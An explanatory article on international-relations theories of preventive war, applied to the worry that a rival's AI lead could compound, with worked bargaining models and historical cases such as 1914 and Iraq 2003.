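# Preventive war incentives when a rival expects a compounding AI lead

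## What are preventive war and a compounding AI lead?

A preventive war is one that a state starts to stop a future shift in power, when the other side is not about to attack. Historians have found this motive in wars going back almost three thousand years. Since about 2024, a number of political scientists and AI researchers have asked whether artificial intelligence could give states a new reason to start one, usually with the United States and China in mind. If one of the two believed that the other's AI lead would compound, with each advance speeding up the next, it might prefer to attack or sabotage the rival's programme while it still could, rather than bargain later from a weaker position.

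### Preventive and preemptive attack

In *Preventive War* (2011), the political scientist Jack Levy reduces the logic of prevention to "better now than later". A declining state, one that expects its relative power to fall, anticipates a weaker position in every negotiation, growing demands from its rival and perhaps a war on worse terms. The shift in power matters more than the particular issue in dispute.

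In a preemptive attack, by contrast, the attacker wants to strike first because it believes the other side is about to attack. The standard example in *Striking First* (2006), a RAND study for the US Air Force by Karl Mueller and colleagues, is Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt, which opened the Six-Day War. Japan's war on Russia in 1904 shows the preventive motive. Russia was completing the Trans-Siberian Railway, enlarging its Far Eastern fleet and fortifying its naval base at Port Arthur, and Japan's leaders feared what Russia could do in East Asia once it had finished.

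Few real cases are purely preventive. RAND treats preemption and prevention as two ends of a continuum, and Levy knows of no war that the preventive motive alone was enough to cause. Levy therefore prefers to speak of a preventive motive or strategy, and uses "preventive war" as shorthand for a war in which that motive was the main cause. Likewise, fear of a rival's AI programme would probably not start a war between states with no other quarrel, but it could worsen an existing dispute, such as the one over Taiwan.

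International law accepts a preemptive attack as self-defence but usually rejects a preventive one, which gives governments a reason to call preventive attacks preemptive. The US National Security Strategy of 2002, for example, used "preemptive" for attacks on enemies who were not yet about to strike. Training a large AI model is not preparation for an imminent attack, so a strike on a state's data centres to stop it would almost always be preventive.

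States can also act on the motive without going to war. The broader term "preventive attack" covers any use of force or sabotage with a preventive aim. In the least visible form, an agent or a cyberattack might corrupt a training run, the long computation in which an AI model learns, without the victim knowing whom to blame. A limited strike goes further, as when Israel bombed only the Osirak nuclear reactor in Iraq in 1981. The most extreme form is full war, such as the US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. Levy draws a narrower boundary and counts covert action as an alternative to preventive war, alongside rearmament and alliances. But Levy also points out that a limited strike can grow into a war if the target retaliates.

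### Four terms from the AI debate

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. Writers differ on how capable it must be. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, require it to do as well as the most competent humans and note that a few researchers think AGI has already arrived. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

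Compute is the computing capacity used to train and run AI models. It consists of specialised chips, most of them in large data centres, so a state could use missiles to attack a rival's AI development.

The fourth term, decisive strategic advantage, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), where it meant technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Between states, it means enough of a lead in power for one state to dominate all others. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use a newer definition in which the holder can secure the outcomes it prefers "across all levers of power" and keep that position indefinitely. They doubt that AI could give a state this advantage over nuclear-armed rivals, because the state would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, and several demanding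 technical conditions would all have to hold. Rendall and colleagues report the opposite worry, that a superintelligence might find submarines and mobile missile launchers or create an impenetrable missile defence.

### The arithmetic of a lead that grows

Most technological leads do not compound. If two programmes follow the same path six months apart, and capability doubles every six months, the leader is always twice as capable as the follower, even as the absolute gap widens from 1 (2 against 1) to 8 (16 against 8).

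In the second case, each doubling takes half as long as the one before: 6 months, then 3, then 1.5, then 0.75. The leader starts at a capability of 1 in each case, and the table assumes smooth growth within each doubling. The follower, six months behind, is still in its first doubling throughout, so its figures are the same in both cases.

| Month | Follower | Leader, steady doubling | Ratio | Leader, accelerating | Ratio |
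|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 1.41 | 2.83 | 2 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 10.5 | 1.68 | 3.36 | 2 | 8 | 4.8 |
| 11.25 | 1.83 | 3.67 | 2 | 16 | 8.7 |

The follower is still six months behind and has not slowed down or made a mistake, but six months is now worth more. At month 6 the two cases are identical, so a government deciding then whether to act would have to rely on a forecast, because it could not tell from the record so far which path its rival was on.

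The usual explanation for why doubling times would shorten is that AI systems take over the work of improving AI. Bostrom used a simple model of this in which the rate of improvement equals the effort applied divided by the difficulty of improving further. If the AI supplies all the effort and the difficulty stays constant, then dI/dt = I/k, where I is capability and k is a constant. Capability then grows exponentially, and a follower at a fixed delay stays at a fixed ratio to the leader's capability. Self-improvement alone therefore does not produce a lead that compounds in the strict sense. For that, either the work has to get easier as the AI gets better, or the effort has to grow faster than capability.

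In Bostrom's second case, improving the AI gets easier. Human effort alone doubles capability every 18 months until the AI contributes as much to its own improvement as the humans do. The next doubling then takes 7.5 months, and within 17.9 months of that point capability has grown a thousandfold. Effort might also grow faster than capability. Rendall and colleagues explain that better AI can help design better chips and produce more of them, and that it attracts more investment. They think the early stages of such a cycle are arguably already visible in the role of AI coding agents in AI engineering.

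A compounding lead has the features that, on Levy's account, make a preventive response more likely. The incentive is stronger both when the expected shift in power is large and when it is permanent. Speed may also matter, because a fast shift leaves the declining state little time to rearm, find allies or reach a settlement. Britain in the mid-1930s expected Germany's gains to be temporary, and Levy treats that expectation as the critical reason it chose appeasement.

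### What could break the pattern

In the accelerating case, the doubling times add up to 12 months, so the leader's capability would be infinite by month 12, and some limit must take effect before then. Suppose the leader stalls at 16, in month 11.25. The follower reaches 16 in month 17.25, so the ratio between them falls from nearly 9 to 1 in six months. Under such diminishing returns, a compounding lead is temporary, and how much it matters depends on what the leader can do before the follower catches up. Bostrom supposed that a leader might use the time to disable the competing projects, which would make the lead permanent.

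Followers can also copy the leader. Bostrom found that in six Cold War technologies, including the fission bomb and the first satellites, the second superpower trailed the first by between about one and 60 months, often with help from espionage and published work. Imitation is easiest when the gap is small; a follower that has fallen far behind may not be able to use what it sees. Stealing the model itself would be even faster, because a trained model is a set of files, and a follower that stole them would not have to repeat the leader's work. Rendall and colleagues cite several writers who think espionage could therefore make any AI advantage short-lived. They also cite sceptics who stress that new ideas must still go through procurement and production before they have any effect, which would slow the conversion of an AI lead into military power.

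In *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Katja Grace (2014) asked why intelligence invested in itself should grow explosively when money invested for profit grows at a steady rate. One participant answered that an intelligence rebuilding its own design would be an entirely new field of investment. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would give a decisive advantage, especially if they took the world by surprise, but he saw little reason to think AI would be exceptional if change came more slowly. The speed of change is still the main technical point in dispute. The table above assumes acceleration and is not evidence that it will happen.

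### Why the expectation is enough

Governments act on forecasts, which can be wrong, so the question of war can be considered without settling the technical dispute. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq largely over suspected weapons programmes, but long searches afterwards found only old and abandoned chemical munitions. Patell and Guest argue that even if AI can never give the United States a decisive advantage, rivals who perceive a severe enough threat may take extreme preventive action. Such a rival would need to believe that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get it, and that the United States would use it against them. Doubt about any of these, or a belief that the advantage would not last, weakens the case for attacking.

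In *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research, Jack Clark (2025) argues that if war becomes more likely when leaders believe in powerful AI, then people who explain the technology's importance to governments may be raising the danger they want to prevent. Clark sees this as a real drawback of informing leaders, but not a good reason to keep them uninformed.

### From Bostrom to the policy debate

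Bostrom was mainly interested in whether one AI project could outrun the rest, and his reasoning already included a compounding lead. In one of his scenarios, the leading project starts six months ahead. It needs nine months to reach the point where the AI drives most of its own improvement, and only three more to reach superintelligence. Its nearest competitor's AI, though also improving fast by then, doesn't begin to drive most of its own improvement until three months later. The book also describes the preventive motive. A powerful state that could not acquire a foreign project by theft or force might destroy it instead, especially if the host country had no effective deterrent.

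By 2024 the idea had become an argument about national strategy. That June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. He thought that in a rapid intelligence explosion a lead of "mere months could be decisive". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes this line as typical of those who expect AI to bring dominance. Aschenbrenner concluded that the United States must win. Later in 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

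In 2025, several writers considered how such a race looks to the state that is behind. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, compared that state to one that learns its enemy will have nuclear weapons next year and must either give in or gamble on destroying the programme. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed turning the threat of sabotage into a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. At RAND, Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), examined which variables from the older literature on preventive war would push states towards attack in this case. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are among those who consider an attack most likely, and Burdette is among those who consider it least likely.

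By 2026 much of the writing was about remedies. Patell and Guest wanted the United States to show that it would not threaten other states' survival even if it could. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advised the country to become resilient enough to avoid disaster whatever course the technology takes. The AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind the scenario *AI 2027*, went further and proposed in July to delay superintelligence until 2040 and spread power over more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). That would leave less room for any one state's lead to compound.

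## Why would a state that expects to fall behind fight now?

War destroys lives and wealth, so for almost any war there should have been a deal that both sides would have preferred. The political scientist James Fearon illustrated this in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) with two states that have to divide $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is then worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

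The same holds when one side is much stronger. A state with an 80% chance of winning would expect $60 from a war, and its opponent would expect nothing. The stronger state will want at least $60 to keep the peace, but the two can still share the $40 that a war would waste. Expecting to become weaker wouldn't change this either if the two states could agree on a division over many years and keep to it.

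Fearon found two good explanations for why rational governments still fail to reach such deals. One is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has reasons to bluff. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russia refused to compromise because its leaders thought Japan would not dare to attack. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies. But the Russians had no reason to believe what Japan said about the quality of its forces, and Japan would have made winning harder by revealing how it planned to win.

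The other explanation is a commitment problem, in which a state cannot commit today to not using the greater power it will have tomorrow. Fearon traces preventive war to this problem, which can arise even when both sides know everything about each other.

### The promise that a rising state cannot make

A rising state wants to avoid an attack while it is still weak. It could promise to keep treating its rival as an equal after pulling ahead, and both states might prefer that deal to a war. But no court or police force can make a state keep such a promise. Once the rising state is stronger, it gains by demanding more, and the declining state knows this in advance.

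A declining state may fight even if it does not expect to be attacked, because, in Fearon's words, it "fears the peace it will have to accept". His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq would not have invaded the United States even if it had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, but controlling so much oil would have given it a great deal of leverage. The same fear can arise when neither government is aggressive or misreads the other's motives. A United States with a large AI lead and no hostile plans could still get better terms from China on trade, technology and Taiwan, and it could not credibly promise never to ask for them. Doubts about US intentions would make the problem worse.

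The declining state has a commitment problem of its own. If it could bind itself to fight later rather than accept worse terms, the rising state would gain nothing from its new strength, and the declining state would not need to fight now. But it cannot bind itself, because once its rival is stronger, it will be better off giving way than fighting.

The preventive motive made German leaders much more willing to risk war in 1914. They feared the growth of Russian military power and what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans, where it could threaten the stability of Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint there, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon doubts that the preventive motive produced the war by itself, because German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

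### Deriving the condition for an attack

Fearon turned this argument into a model with two states and many periods. In each period they divide a prize worth 1. The rising state demands a share, and the declining state either accepts or goes to war. The winner of a war takes the whole prize in that period and every later one. The rising state's chance of winning is p1 in the first period and a higher p2 in every later period. War costs the declining state c. Both states value a benefit in the next period at a fraction δ of the same benefit now, so the whole stream of prizes is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ), which is 10 when δ = 0.9.

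1. Fighting now gives the declining state a chance of 1 − p1 of winning the whole stream, minus the cost. Its value is (1 − p1)/(1 − δ) − c.
2. After the shift, fighting would be worth only (1 − p2)/(1 − δ) − c. The rising state offers exactly this much and no more. Its own share in each period is therefore p2 + c(1 − δ).
3. In the first period, the most that the rising state can offer is the entire prize, worth 1. The best peace that the declining state can hope for is therefore worth 1 + δ[(1 − p2)/(1 − δ) − c].
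4. The declining state attacks if the value in step 1 is greater than the value in step 3. Multiplying both by 1 − δ and cancelling terms leaves

δp2 − p1 > c(1 − δ)².

The left side is roughly the size of the shift, and the right side is the cost of war, scaled down because the declining state bears that cost once but loses power permanently. The first period's prize limits how much the rising state can concede in advance. If it could concede enough at the start to make up for all its later demands, it could prevent any kind of attack.

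### A small shift and a large one

Suppose δ = 0.9 and p1 = 0.4, so the declining state is still slightly stronger. If the rival's chance of winning will rise only to 0.45, the left side is 0.405 − 0.4 = 0.005 and the right side is 0.01c. The declining state attacks only if c is below 0.5, or half of one period's prize. Few real wars involve losses that small, so a shift of this size should almost never lead to war.

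The formula gives an impossible result if the rival's chance will rise to 0.9. The left side is then 0.41, which would allow an attack at any cost below 41, even though the whole stream of prizes is worth only 10. The error is in step 2, where the formula gives the rising state a share of 4.9 at c = 40, nearly five times the prize. A state that would lose more than it gained by fighting can always concede everything and end up with zero.

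With p2 = 0.9, this floor applies when c exceeds 1, because a later war then has negative value. Peace is worth at most 1, the prize in the first period, and war now is worth 6 − c, so the declining state attacks if c is below 5.

The table gives the corrected results for several sizes of shift. Its last two columns compare peace and war when c = 1.

| Rival's later chance of winning (p2) | Attacks if c is below | Best peace, c = 1 | War now, c = 1 |
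|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.5 | 5.05 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 2.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The highest war cost the declining state will accept rises steeply at first, then levels off at 5 once the rival's later chances are even. It levels off because the state cannot lose more than the whole prize in peace, however large it expects the rival's lead to be. A more dramatic forecast widens the gap between the payoffs of war and peace when war costs little, but a rational government would still not accept a war that costs more than 5.

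In any ordinary dispute, a nuclear war would cost far more than this limit, so the incentive to attack disappears. Because c measures the cost of war relative to the value of the prize, the same war has a lower c for a state that expects to lose its independence than for one that expects to lose an argument over an island. But even when the prize is the state's entire future, which is worth 10, a war that destroys that future whoever wins costs about 10, twice the limit. To attack, a government would have to believe that it could keep the war limited or escape most of the retaliation.

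Fearon's model is least realistic when war would be very destructive. Because the rising state makes all the demands, a declining state has to give up everything if war would be even worse for it. In practice, nuclear-armed states have more leverage, since a rival can't be sure they would give in to an extreme demand. An AI lead that could neutralise a nuclear arsenal, which Rendall and colleagues worry about, would remove that leverage and make the later peace look much worse to the declining state. But to prevent this by war, that state would have to attack a rival whose own arsenal works today.

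### Why speed matters as much as size

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, generalised Fearon's result. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power within a single period is greater than the surplus. The surplus is what remains of the prize after each side has received as much as it could get by fighting. It exists because war is wasteful, and the rising state can offer it to the declining state in return for peace.

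The rise from 0.4 to 0.9 shows the effect of speed. With c = 1, the declining state attacks if the whole rise comes in one period. If the rise takes ten periods, at 0.05 a period, the condition for an attack never holds. The rising state can leave its rival 95% of the prize in the first period, 90% in the next, and so on down to 50% in the tenth, and then take everything. Those shares are together worth 5, which is what the declining state would expect from fighting at the start. Either rise would eventually leave the declining state with nothing, but the slow one lets the rising state compensate it along the way.

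A compounding lead would grow in small steps at first and larger ones later. Suppose the rival's chances of winning a war go from 0.40 to 0.42, 0.46, 0.54 and 0.70. The declining state would let the first two steps pass and attack at 0.46, just before the jump to 0.54. A period in these models is the time two governments need to revise their bargain. If AI capabilities grew several-fold in months while diplomats took years to reach an agreement, the entire rise would amount to a single step. Slowing the rise could in principle prevent a war, although the promise to go slowly would itself need enforcing.

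In Fearon's model, war has a fixed cost, which matters little to very patient states compared with a permanent loss of power. Powell instead let war destroy a fraction d of the prize in every period, and let the declining state make the offers. If the states are patient enough, the declining state attacks when the rise in its rival's chance of winning, multiplied by 1 − d, exceeds d. A war that destroys 20% of the prize is then worth fighting only to stop a rise of more than 25 percentage points. If war destroys half the prize, no rise is large enough. If the rival starts with a 40% chance of winning, that chance can rise by at most 60 points, so even the certainty of later defeat would not justify a war that destroys more than 37.5% of the prize. Both ways of modeling the cost therefore lead to the same conclusion about nuclear war.

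The same mechanism can make a concession dangerous when the thing conceded is a source of power. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands, partly because it believed Stalin would use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Advanced chips are somewhat similar, because a state that sells or surrenders computing capacity to settle one dispute may be weaker in the next.

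Powell described another cause of war that requires no shift in power. Deterring a rival costs money every year, and a government may think a war would be cheaper than paying forever. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that the indefinite cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union could drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. He wondered whether the country would then have a duty to start the war at the best moment. Eisenhower apparently believed that deterrence would work but worried about its cost. A state that could keep up in AI only by devoting a very large part of its economy to the race might reason the same way.

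### Build-ups that a rival can see, and build-ups it cannot

Fearon's model takes the shift in power as given, as when one economy outgrows another. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments, which a government can decide not to make.

Suppose first that the declining state can see the other government's investment as soon as it begins. If the resulting shift in power would be large enough to justify a war, the declining state will attack when the work starts. The other government expects this and doesn't invest, because a war would leave it worse off than staying as it is. If the shift would be too small to justify a war, the other government invests and the two sides adjust their bargain. Neither case leads to war.

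When a rival can't see a government's investment, the government may be tempted to build in secret and reveal the result once it is too late to prevent. It would have good reason to try this if the rival never attacked without proof, but if it always tried, the rival would stop waiting for proof. Both sides therefore have to be unpredictable, and Debs and Monteiro conclude that a state may strike without conclusive evidence that its target is arming.

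Using the earlier numbers, we can calculate how likely a hidden programme must be for the declining state to attack. Let q be the probability that the rival has one. A hidden programme will raise the rival's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.9 by the next period. Without one, its chance stays at 0.4. If c = 1, fighting now is worth 5. If the declining state waits, it gets at most 1 in this period, and its position in the next period will be worth 5 if there was no programme and nothing if there was. With the next period discounted by 0.9, waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 5 × (1 − q), so the declining state attacks if q is above 1/9, or about 11%. If c = 4, q has to be above 44%.

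A state that attacked with just enough suspicion to justify war would often be wrong. Even if it judged the odds correctly, eight out of nine attacks would hit a rival with no programme when c = 1, and five out of nine would when c = 4. The ability to fight a preventive war with small losses thus discourages real programmes but makes mistaken attacks easier to justify. The 2003 invasion of Iraq fits this pattern.

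An AI programme is the kind of investment Debs and Monteiro describe, but two of its features weaken their case for expecting peace. Giving up advanced AI would also mean giving up its civilian uses, so a government would be more reluctant to abandon it than to abandon a bomb. And threats of full-scale war between nuclear powers are hard to believe, so even a visible AI programme would probably go ahead. That need not cause a war, since a state that can't credibly threaten one usually has no good reason to start one either. The danger is greater when the rival can only guess at the programme's progress and thinks it could attack with little loss to itself. How much of an AI programme outsiders could see is disputed.

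### When to strike

A government that has decided it could not accept a rival's success must still choose when to attack. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models this choice for nuclear weapons. One state can invest in a bomb programme, and the other receives imperfect information about its efforts and progress. If the two can't reach a non-proliferation deal, the second state waits to attack until the bomb seems imminent.

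Waiting makes sense because war is costly and the programme may stall. The calculation above also shows when a state should be willing to wait, if q now stands for the chance that a known programme will succeed within the next period. With c = 1, the state can wait if this chance is below 11% and the rival concedes the entire prize in the meantime. If the rival concedes only 60% of the prize, the limit falls to about 2%. Concessions can therefore delay a war even when they can't settle the dispute permanently.

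In Bas and Coe's model, the observer has only limited information about the programme, so the outcome depends a good deal on luck. The programme may advance faster than the observer realises and produce a bomb by surprise, or a false alarm may lead to a crisis or a mistaken war. Once the state has its bomb, the danger of preventive war is over. Bas and Coe prove that, in this part of the model, the two sides strike a new bargain that reflects the new balance of power and do not go to war.

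A preventive attack is therefore most likely in a fairly narrow period, when the threat already looks real and an attack could still work. For a nuclear weapons programme, the end of that period is reasonably clear, because a state either has a usable weapon or doesn't. AI has no agreed equivalent, so a government might think several times that the decisive moment was near, or learn of it only afterwards. If the lead compounded, the time between the first convincing signs and the last chance for a successful attack could also be very short, and a government that feared this would be tempted to act on weaker evidence.

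Better tools for stopping a nuclear weapons programme do not always help. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, which summarises work by Bas and Coe, explains that improved intelligence, sabotage and the ability to attack can all have counterintuitive effects, and that a policy which discourages one state from seeking the bomb may encourage another. One plausible reason is that a government that trusts its intelligence and its bombers can wait longer before acting, which gives the other state more chances to get the bomb undetected.

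### A strike that fails or only buys time

In Fearon's model a war ends the rivalry, since the loser never challenges the winner again. A limited strike on a reactor or a data centre may miss, and even if it succeeds, the rival may rebuild. The condition for an attack therefore needs three changes. The benefit must count only what the declining state keeps while the rival is delayed, and it must be multiplied by the chance that the strike works. The expected losses from attacking must also include the chance of a larger war and any extra effort the rival puts into its programme afterwards.

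These changes can remove most of the incentive to fight. Take the rise to 0.9 again, and suppose that a successful strike would postpone it by two periods. Even if the rival conceded the whole prize during that time, the delay would be worth at most 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. With an even chance of success, the strike's expected benefit is at most about 0.86, whereas the state would accept a cost of up to 5 for a war that settled everything.

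An attacker also loses much less from a strike than from a war if the victim does not respond, so sabotage might attract a government that would never consider an invasion. But a small risk of escalation can outweigh this advantage. If the attacker loses 0.2 from the strike itself and would lose another 50 in a war, a 5% chance of war makes its expected loss 2.7, more than three times the benefit. A 1% chance reduces the expected loss to 0.7, and the strike becomes worthwhile. The case for sabotage thus depends heavily on probabilities that no government can estimate well.

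Short delays are more useful when something else is likely to change in the meantime. A declining state might use two periods to catch up, or the rival's government might fall. If nothing changes, the declining state will face the same choice when the delay runs out, against a rival that has probably hidden or hardened its programme. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) raise a related objection to the whole theory in *The Armed Peace*. They argue that large and rapid shifts in power don't fully explain a war without an account of how fighting solves the commitment problem that caused it. Fighting over AI would solve that problem only if it removed the rival's ability to rise again, and destroying chips would leave the rival's researchers and their knowledge in place.

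### What the models assume

Fearon and Powell assume that both governments know the size of the coming shift. With AI, they would be working from forecasts and might well disagree. A rising state that doesn't believe in its own lead would see no reason to offer the concessions that might prevent the attack. Fearon left the combination of preventive motives and private information for later research, though it probably matters most here.

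Each state in these models is also a single actor that weighs costs and benefits for the whole country. Fearon acknowledged that leaders may enjoy the gains of a war while others bear the costs. Powell modeled a case in which winning a war helps the ruling faction stay in power. That faction may then choose to fight even though a deal would be better for the country.

The models also allow a declining state only to fight or concede, whereas a real government could look for allies, build up its own forces or try to copy the leader's technology. Each of these would reduce or slow the expected shift in power, so the simple condition overstates how often a state should attack. But the models assume that peace can never be worse than losing everything in dispute, which may understate the incentive to attack if a government fears that a rival with superintelligence could do something worse to it.

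Meeting the condition also does not make war certain in any real case. *War Is in the Error Term*, published four years after Fearon's article, argued that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether any particular war breaks out is partly a matter of chance. The models are better suited to comparing situations. They give good reasons to expect more danger when the shift is faster and when the expected losses from war are smaller.

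History contradicts one prediction, that a rising state will keep the peace because time is on its side. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) name Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak, rising states that went to war anyway. In Organski's power transition theory, the challenger is the dangerous party, while Copeland, in his dynamic differentials theory, agrees with Fearon that it is the state that fears decline.

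## Which state strikes first, the one in decline or the one rising?

Political scientist Dale Copeland argued in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that wars among all the great powers usually begin when the state with the strongest military believes it will soon fall far behind. A rising state can wait until it is stronger, and a weak one can't expect to win. Wei Zongyou explains in *Another Realist Interpretation of the Origins of Major War* (2002) that Copeland wanted a theory that would hold for every major war in history, so he left out causes that were short-lived or hard to pin down and concentrated on power.

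### What makes decline look deep and inevitable

Copeland's dynamic differentials theory distinguishes between military, economic and potential power. Economic power is a state's total output, and potential power is whatever the state could later turn into output, such as population, land, raw materials and technical knowledge.

Copeland considers the most dangerous position to be that of a state with the best army in the system but a smaller economy and a much smaller population than its rival. Its army will probably never again be so strong relative to the rival's, and it has no reserves for an arms race. A state with the larger economy and population can let its army fall behind for a while because it can rebuild, so its decline isn't inevitable, though it may be deep.

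A declining state can also resist decline by means short of war. In Copeland's account, its leaders choose from policies that range from conciliation through deterrence to provoking a crisis and, at the extreme, deliberate war. A harder line does more to stop the decline but carries more risk of unplanned war. A moderately worried government may therefore provoke a crisis and accept some of that risk. Rendall and colleagues cite Copeland when they suggest that states might risk nuclear war to deny a rival a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

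The number of great powers affects how strong a state must be before it attacks. In a system of five, a state with 40% of all military power would still be weaker than the other four combined, so it needs a large lead over each of them. Levy, drawing partly on Copeland, adds that states in such a system have reason for caution because a declining state has a better chance of finding allies, and a state that exhausts itself in a war becomes vulnerable to the powers that stayed out. With only two great powers, these restraints are much weaker, and Copeland thinks even a state slightly weaker than its rival may attack.

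### Germany's fear of Russia in 1914

Copeland's main example is Germany before the First World War. Germany had the best army in Europe and made more than three times as much steel as Russia. But Russia had about two and a half times as many people and forty times as much land, and was industrialising quickly. Germany led in military and economic power but was far behind in potential power, and no reform at home could change that.

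German leaders worried about how strong Russia would be by 1917, when it expected to have finished reforming its army and modernising its railways. Germany's war plan relied on defeating France in about six weeks, while Russia was still assembling its troops, and better railways would let Russia assemble them sooner. According to Levy, German military leaders were confident that they could beat Russia alone for years to come, but feared that by 1917 they might not be able to win a war against Russia and France together.

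Copeland goes further than most historians and argues that German leaders wanted a major war in July 1914 and steered the crisis towards it. On this reading, they had held back in earlier crises because they weren't ready. When Moltke, the chief of the general staff, urged war in December 1912, Admiral Tirpitz asked for an 18-month delay so the navy could use the widened Kiel Canal, which opened in June 1914. German leaders also insisted on letting Russia mobilise first. Levy cites this as an example of a government that wants a preventive war but wants its rival to take the blame.

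Lebow, in *The Past and Future of War* (2010), argues that standing mattered more than security in the same crisis. Austria-Hungary's leaders saw the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand as a challenge that diplomacy could not answer, and the Kaiser saw himself as the Austrian emperor's second in a duel. Lebow and Daniel Tompkins, writing in Washington Monthly (2016), add that Vienna and Berlin expected Russia to stand aside. If Russia did fight, they expected France to remain neutral, and they were convinced that Britain would stay out in any case. With those expectations, Berlin thought it was backing a small war against Serbia.

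The two sides disagree about what German leaders expected, and the evidence fits a position between them, close to Fearon's. German leaders would probably have been content with a quick Austrian victory that divided their rivals. They accepted the risk of a much larger war because 1914 seemed a better year to fight one than 1917.

Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 fits Copeland's theory less well. He explains it by the same fear of decline, because trade restrictions threatened to cut Japan off from resources it badly needed. But Japan was much weaker than the United States, with an economy that Lebow and Tompkins put at one-eleventh the size. Levy calls this an important exception to the rule that weak states rarely attack stronger ones whose advantage is growing. It matters for AI because a state that expects a permanent technological disadvantage may already be the weaker one.

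### The dissatisfied challenger

A. F. K. Organski had argued nearly the opposite in his textbook *World Politics* (1958). He pictured the world's states as a pyramid, with one dominant state at the top that gains most from the existing order. Countries industrialise at different times, so their relative power changes. As long as the dominant state is far ahead, no other state can seriously challenge it. The danger comes when a large state that dislikes the order catches up, because it can then hope to rewrite by force rules it had little part in making.

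Organski and Jacek Kugler tested this power transition theory in *The War Ledger* (1980), using gross national product as their measure of power. They looked at 20 pairings of leading powers since the mid-nineteenth century. In ten of them one state was overtaking the other, and five of those ten led to war. None of the other ten did, even where the two states were about equal. If the five war cases had fallen at random among the 20 pairings, all five would have been among the overtakings about once in 60 tries. The result is weaker than it looks because a world war counts once for every pair of leading powers that fought each other in it.

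The book also revised the theory's timing. Organski had expected the challenger to attack before it caught up, but he and Kugler found that wars tended to begin after the overtaking. They also found that defeated powers usually recovered within 15 to 20 years to roughly where they would have been without the war. If that holds more generally, a declining state that wins a preventive war delays its rival by about a generation.

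One state can overtake another without a war. Britain did not fight to stop the United States from passing it at the end of the nineteenth century. Power transition theorists argue that this was because the United States was largely satisfied with the order Britain had built. Copeland would say that Britain had other great powers to worry about and no military superiority it could have used in North America. Both explanations are plausible, and we can't tell from this case which is right.

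Power transition theory is weakest at explaining why a rising challenger would fight instead of waiting. Kim and Morrow (1992) argue that if both sides can foresee a shift in power, the dissatisfied state's demands will be met step by step as it rises, so grievances never build up into a major war. Parity has no special importance in their model, because a predictable rise should have the same effect on a state's demands whether it ends at 70%, 100% or 130% of the declining state's capabilities. To explain a war, power transition theorists need a dominant state that refuses to make concessions, or a challenger that wants something its rival can't concede gradually, such as first place.

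### Why the counts disagree

Other researchers have counted wars between rising and dominant powers and reached very different totals. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, which accompanies Graham Allison's book *Destined for War*, lists 16 cases over 500 years in which a rising power challenged a ruling one, 12 of which ended in war. Lebow examined 94 wars since 1648 that involved at least one great or rising power, and found that rising and dominant powers fought each other in only two, when England joined France's war against Spain in 1648 and when China fought the United States in Korea in 1950.

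Much of the difference comes from definitions. Lebow recognises no dominant power between Napoleon's defeat in 1815 and American entry into the First World War in 1917, so no war in that century could qualify. He also codes the Germany of 1914 as an established great power, not a rising one. Allison's list is also open to question because its compilers chose the rivalries knowing how each had ended, and a reader who doubts a few of the choices will get a different rate of war.

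*Lost in transition* (Lebow and Valentino 2009) argues more broadly against power transition theory. It finds that transitions are very rare and mostly peaceful, that wars cause transitions more often than transitions cause wars, and that fighting seldom resolves the conflicts of interest a transition creates. The last finding is as much a problem for Copeland's account, in which the declining state attacks, as for Organski's, in which the rising challenger does.

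Lebow's figures on motives are more direct evidence about preventive war. Of the 107 motives he coded for the 94 wars, 62 (58%) were standing and 19 (18%) were security. Preventive war is only one part of the security category, which he defined broadly to be fair to his opponents. On these figures, fear of decline is an uncommon reason for starting a war. But the figures depend on one scholar's reading of what leaders wanted, and such readings can differ widely, as they do for 1914. Lebow gave security and standing equal weight for that war, although he thinks standing was the main motive.

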